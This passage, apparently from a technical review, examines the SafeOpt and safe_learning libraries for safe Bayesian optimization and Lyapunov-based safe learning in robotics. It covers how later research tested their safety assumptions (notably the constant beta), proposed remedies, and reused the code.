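The theoretical algorithm also chooses the policy and the level set together to make the region as large as possible. That optimization is intractable and does not account for performance. Gradient descent on the penalized cost may produce a policy with a smaller region, but this does not affect safety because the new policy still has to pass the check.

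As with SafeOpt, Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced the theorem's growing β with a constant 2, and this affects safety. They describe the result as a high-probability decrease "per-state, rather than jointly over the state space", but the level-set argument requires the decrease at every state in the region. For a single Gaussian prediction, an interval with β = 2 contains the true value about 95% of the time. Errors at neighbouring states are closely related, so the risk does not multiply across the grid as it would if they were independent, but the overall probability of a false certificate is unknown. They say their practical algorithm retains its safety guarantees, which is true with the theorem's β but not for the experiment as they ran it.

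The theorems also assume that the system's dynamics are deterministic. They allow noise in the measurements but not in the motion, so the guarantee doesn't cover a gust of wind that pushes a drone off course.

### Why the grid limits the number of states

The pendulum has two state variables, and its notebook uses a grid of 2,001 by 1,501 points, or about three million. A pendulum on a moving cart has four, so a grid with 2,000 points per variable would have 16 trillion points, and the GP would need to make a prediction at every one.

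The spacing also must shrink as variables are added, because distance in the theory is the sum of the differences in all coordinates. If each variable runs from −1 to 1 and τ is 0.01, one variable needs 101 points, two need about 40,000 and four need about 26 billion.

The *inverted pendulum* notebook, written for an older version of the code, has a warning that it "will run very slowly", mainly because of the repeated GP predictions. One listed improvement is to evaluate only the states close to the boundary of the safe set, since no others can enlarge the region. Speed matters less than for a controller that must recalculate while the machine is moving, because the current policy can stay in use until the next one is ready.

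With the option `adaptive=True`, the package makes the grid finer only where necessary. In the worked example with an exact model, a grid point at |x| = 1 passes with any τ below 0.25, because v falls steeply there, while a point at |x| = 0.2 needs τ below 0.01. An adaptive grid can therefore be 25 times coarser at the edge than near the centre. This saves a lot of computation, but the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

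### A Lyapunov function that learns its shape

Even with a perfect model and a very fine grid, safe_learning may certify only part of the true region of attraction, because it can certify only level sets of v. If v is quadratic, these are ellipses. When the true region is long and slanted with corners, the largest ellipse that fits inside it leaves out many safe states, and the algorithm can never collect data there.

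In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) train v itself to match the region. They define v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), where φ is a neural network that outputs a list of numbers, so v is the sum of their squares and never negative. They constrain the weights and activation functions so that every layer outputs zero only when its input is zero. This makes v zero at the rest point and positive everywhere else, whatever the network has learned. Training then only has to make v fall at each step over as large a region as possible. The package includes their method as the example notebook `lyapunov_function_learning.ipynb`.

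Richards and colleagues treat this as a classification problem, in which v should be below 1 inside the true region and above 1 outside it. Since the true region is unknown, the algorithm starts from the largest level set that passes the grid check and samples states from a slightly larger one. It simulates each state forward for a fixed number of steps and labels it safe if the system ends up in the certified set, since the system will recover from there. The algorithm trains the network on these labels, with a heavy penalty for safe states at which v does not fall, and then certifies a new level set.

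They tested the method on a simulated pendulum with a fixed linear controller and limited torque, using a network with three layers of 64 units. After 18 updates, the certified set had taken on the slanted shape of the true region and covered most of it. It was clearly larger than the ellipse from standard linear control theory, and also larger than the set from a sixth-degree polynomial. The polynomial comparison is less informative because the software used to find the polynomial could not represent the torque limit, so it optimized the polynomial for a pendulum without one.

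The certified region can shrink from one training update to the next, especially when v stops falling near the rest point, and the method isn't guaranteed to reach the full region. The experiment used the true dynamics for both the simulations and the grid check. Richards and colleagues proposed using the GP's mean prediction to shape v during safe learning, which could let the region grow with fewer measurements, but they did not test this.

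## How later research has tested, extended and replaced the code

The safety of both packages depends on the true function lying within the interval μ ± βσ. If it doesn't, SafeOpt may run an unsafe setting, and safe_learning may certify a region from which the system does not recover. Most later work on this problem concerns SafeOpt, and much of it concerns how to choose β.

### The β that the theory requires

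Instead of the theorem's growing β, the package uses a constant, by default 2 in the current SafeOpt documentation. Christian Fiedler, Johanna Menn, Lukas Kreisköther and Sebastian Trimpe of RWTH Aachen University studied the difference in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). They use a form of the theoretical β that a computer can calculate from the data. If the GP assumes the correct noise variance s², it is

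β = B + √(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

where B is the bound on the function's RKHS norm, K the matrix of kernel values between the tested inputs and δ the accepted probability of failure.

The formula includes B because a function with a large norm can differ greatly from the GP's prediction. Under a kernel with variance 1, a function with norm 10 can reach a value of 10, but before any measurement the interval with β = 2 only covers −2 to 2.

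In the example from SafeOpt's documentation, setting β = 2 classifies 46 of the 100 candidates as safe after the first measurement. With B = 10 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives a β of about 14.3, which classifies only 6 as safe. Older versions of the bound were even more cautious or hard to calculate. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2024) that this is why every earlier implementation of SafeOpt, as far as they know, replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb.

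### What happens with β = 2

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the interval on its own. They generated 100 artificial functions with an RKHS norm of 10, and 10,000 noisy data sets for each. They fitted a GP with the correct kernel to every data set and checked whether the interval with β = 2 contained the whole function. The interval failed for an average of 2,727 of each function's 10,000 data sets, or about 27%. The standard deviation was 3,882, close to the highest value possible with that average, so the interval must have failed almost every time for some functions and almost never for many others.

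Some of the intervals' failures may have been far from any data. According to the preprint of *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, the measurements lay between 0 and 1, but the check covered −2 to 2. The journal version gives only the range from 0 to 1.

An interval can fail without causing harm, for example at a setting that the algorithm never tries. The team therefore also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of the 100 functions, with β = 2. In the text of the paper, they describe one function for which 2,862 runs broke the safety limit. Their full results show that this was the worst of the 100 functions and that, on average, 3.95% of runs broke the limit.

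These figures are for the original algorithm with a correct Lipschitz constant. Fiedler and his co-authors left out the GP-only variant, the package's default, because they thought an algorithm should use a known Lipschitz constant. The default mode's failure rate is unknown. It could well be higher, because the Lipschitz rule needs a correct interval only at settings already classified as safe, while the default mode relies on the interval at the new setting.

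The preprint also used synthetic test functions and set the safety threshold only slightly below each function's average value, so a large part of the range was unsafe. A wrong interval would cause fewer accidents on a machine with a wide safe region.

Published robot experiments have worked with constant values of β. The drone flights used 2, and other teams have used 3 and 4. Fiedler and colleagues accept that a constant can be a useful heuristic, but object that nobody can find the right one by trial and error when a single error is unacceptable. They conclude that SafeOpt as people use it "yields cautious behavior" and does not guarantee safety. That seems a fair reading, especially since a team that crashes its robot may change the settings and report only the later runs.

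The package's `beta` argument accepts either a constant or a function of the time step. A user who knew B could therefore enter a theoretical value without changing the library, but B is difficult to find.

### Remedies and their assumptions

Real-β-SafeOpt, the Aachen team's first remedy, is the original algorithm with β computed from the formula above. It keeps the theoretical guarantee but requires a correct B, and the team knows of no way to derive one from ordinary engineering knowledge.

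Their second algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), removes B and the GP from the safety test. After measuring a score y at a setting a, it adds every setting a′ that satisfies

y − E − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ fmin

to the safe set, where E is the largest possible measurement error. With a score of 1, a threshold of 0, E = 0.05 and L = 5, every setting within 0.19 of the tested one is safe. The true performance at a is at least y − E, and it cannot fall faster than L allows, so the guarantee holds with certainty if L and E are correct. The GP now only chooses which safe setting to try next, and the user can adjust β freely without affecting safety.

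The team compared the methods on the same 100 functions, whose true norm was 10:

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that could not start exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
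| LoSBO, β = 2 | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Even with the correct B, almost a third of the Real-β-SafeOpt runs never got started, and doubling B more than doubled that share. Setting B too low made some runs unsafe again, as did using a kernel with a length-scale four times too long. With that kernel, the paper reports 12.57% unsafe runs overall but 9.43% for the worst function, which cannot both be right.

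LoSBO did best in this comparison, but it was given a correct Lipschitz constant and a correct limit on the noise. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that both are usually unknown and that the Lipschitz constant is hard to estimate. The Aachen team replies that engineers can often get one from physics or a detailed simulation. They agree that nobody should estimate it from trials on the machine, because those trials would already have to be safe. LoSBO also has no proof that it explores everything it safely could. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so any noise limit E is only an approximation.

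*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates B from the measurements. At each step, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data so far and calculates their norms. It then chooses a B near the largest of these norms, discarding only as many of the top values as a statistical theorem allows. A neural network trained on artificial functions provides a second estimate, which can raise B but not lower it.

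This works if the norm of the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the true function's distribution, so the random functions represent a prior belief about the machine. The guarantee is also weaker than SafeOpt's theoretical one. With the settings in their experiments, the probability of a completely safe run is about 89%, and this figure holds only with 99% confidence. The estimates were better than this in tests, where the algorithm underestimated the norm for only 2 of 200 functions.

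Researchers compared a new algorithm with SafeOpt on a function with a norm of 5. When SafeOpt used a guessed norm of 25, it was too cautious to find the optimum, and with a guess of 1 it ran unsafe experiments. In a simulated moon landing, SafeOpt with a low guess crashed the lander. The new algorithm avoided both the excessive caution and the unsafe experiments. It also tuned two parameters of a real pendulum on a rotating arm in 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment. The team ran SafeOpt with guessed norms instead of the package's constant β, so these results do not directly measure the package's performance.

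Another approach allows a limited number of failures. Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, build on a method by Zhang and colleagues that adjusts β during the experiments. An unsafe trial raises β and a safe one lowers it slightly, which keeps the share of unsafe trials over the whole series at or below a limit the user sets. The method needs no B. It suits problems that can tolerate, say, one bad result in a hundred, but is less suitable for drones, which may be destroyed by a single failure.

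### Who has reused the SafeOpt code

The clearest case of reuse is GoSafeOpt, by Sukhija, Turchetta, Lindner and colleagues (2023). Unlike SafeOpt, it can reach a safe region separated from the known one by unsafe settings, because it monitors the machine's state during an experiment. It first learns which states a known safe controller can recover from. It then tries a setting outside the safe set and switches back to the safe controller if the state gets close to the edge of the recoverable region. The user therefore has to measure the state continuously and be able to intervene in time.

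*GoSafeOpt* "builds upon the SafeOpt code", according to its repository, which links to Berkenkamp's package. In the list of contributions, Sukhija credits Berkenkamp with SafeOpt and SafeOptSwarm and himself with the new algorithm.

Avery and colleagues also reused code: they state in an appendix that part of theirs is based on the work of Berkenkamp and his co-authors, under the MIT licence. Their experiments use film ratings and a simulated chemical reaction, whereas Berkenkamp wrote the package for robots.

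Other groups wrote their own implementations. The repository for LoSBO contains a grid version of SafeOpt, and its README does not mention Berkenkamp's package. The Learning & Neural Systems Group at Tsinghua University, headed by Yanan Sui, the first author of the 2015 SafeOpt paper, wrote a newer implementation of the original algorithm in the machine-learning library PyTorch. The code requires Python 3.13, released in October 2024, and was on GitHub by February 2026. Its example takes a Lipschitz constant from the user and still sets β to 2.

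*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, presents a safe method for systems with many parameters, such as simulated human bodies. For their comparisons, the researchers reimplemented the competing algorithms in BoTorch, a library for Bayesian optimization built on PyTorch. They too kept β at 2, even after published criticism of using a constant value.

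SafeOpt also remains a standard baseline. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the paper's own algorithm, CoLSafe, on a seven-joint robot arm, using the SafeOpt settings from the GoSafeOpt work. CoLSafe replaces the GP with a weighted average of nearby measurements and needs a known Lipschitz constant. In simulation, CoLSafe's safe set was larger than SafeOpt's after the first iteration and had stopped growing by the 60th, while SafeOpt explored more slowly. The size of both safe sets depends on constants the user chooses, so a different Lipschitz constant could change this result.

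CoLSafe also needs less computing time. With a standard GP, computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as much data takes about eight times as long. This hardly matters for 30 drone flights, but it does for thousands of measurements or on the small processor inside a machine.

### Uses of the method without the package

The SafeOpt method has spread further than the code. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner et al. (2022) tuned two accelerators at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, with up to 16 parameters and more than 200 constraints. On one of them, they minimized a weighted sum of about 60 signals, mostly from monitors that detect particles escaping from the beam. Their algorithm is a variant of safe Bayesian optimization that limits how far the settings can move in one step. Their summary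 gives no sign that they used Berkenkamp's package, which would have trouble with a grid over 16 parameters.

Fiedler and colleagues list automatically adjusting deep brain stimulation to treat tremor as another application. In chemical engineering, *Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering* (2025) adapts SafeOpt and compares it with several other safe methods. These projects show demand for the algorithm, but they don't show that anyone installed the library.

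### What became of safe_learning

Most documented reuse of safe_learning is by its own authors, as with the Lyapunov neural network. According to its README, the package replaced an older Berkenkamp repository for estimating regions of attraction. No public port to PyTorch or a current version of TensorFlow seems to exist.

*Stable Learning Control*, a later collection of reinforcement-learning algorithms with stability guarantees by rickstaa, builds on a 2020 method by Han and colleagues that trains a Lyapunov function together with the policy. It does not use safe_learning's grid.

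*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) treats the 2017 paper behind the package as the main example of expanding a safe region with a learned model. The review says this approach gives a concrete answer to where the system is safe. It also lists obstacles to using the approach on complex robots: it needs a safe initial policy, its margins are cautious, and these robots have many state variables. Overcoming these obstacles would require changing the method itself, so porting the old code would not help much.

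### How much the open code mattered

The most obvious measures of interest in the libraries are GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark or recommend a project, and forks, which are copies that others can modify. SafeOpt had 142 stars and 51 forks in January 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, and 153 stars by August 2026, according to OpenTrain. safe_learning had 232 stars and 65 forks in April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms.

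Stars are weak evidence of use. safe_learning has far more of them than SafeOpt, although it is much harder to install and has less documented reuse. People may have starred it out of interest in safe reinforcement learning, without ever running it. Forks are better evidence that someone intended to work with the code, but many are never changed.

Citations cannot settle the question either. In the README on GitHub, Berkenkamp asks users of SafeOpt to cite one of the two robotics papers, so a citation looks the same whether someone ran the code, borrowed the idea or criticized it. Avery and colleagues cite the journal version of the 2016 paper both as an example of safe Bayesian optimization and as the source of their code, but they disclose the reuse only in the appendix. Other researchers may have used the package and cited the paper without mentioning the software.

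The spread of SafeOpt also has good explanations that do not involve the package. The 2015 paper offered a proof of safety and an algorithm simple enough that several groups later reimplemented it. The drone flights showed roboticists that the method worked on real hardware. Personal connections mattered too. Krause, who was Berkenkamp's adviser, and Turchetta, who worked with Berkenkamp on safe_learning, both helped write GoSafeOpt. So did Trimpe and Baumann, who went on to write several of the papers that test or replace SafeOpt. Krause also co-wrote the accelerator study. These researchers would probably have known about the method without a public repository.

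Fiedler and colleagues note that the variant without a Lipschitz constant became particularly popular in robotics. The package runs this variant by default, so the code may have contributed to its popularity. But the drone paper recommended the same variant and could alone explain that popularity.

The best evidence for the role of open code is therefore the two projects that name it as a source. For GoSafeOpt, the package gave Sukhija a working particle-swarm search to extend, and the MIT licence let him publish the result. The other project, by Avery and her colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, is stronger evidence because they have no obvious connection to Berkenkamp's circle. These two cases show that the code saved some researchers work, but they are far too few to show that SafeOpt would have spread more slowly without it. For safe_learning, there is not even this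 much evidence from outside the original group.
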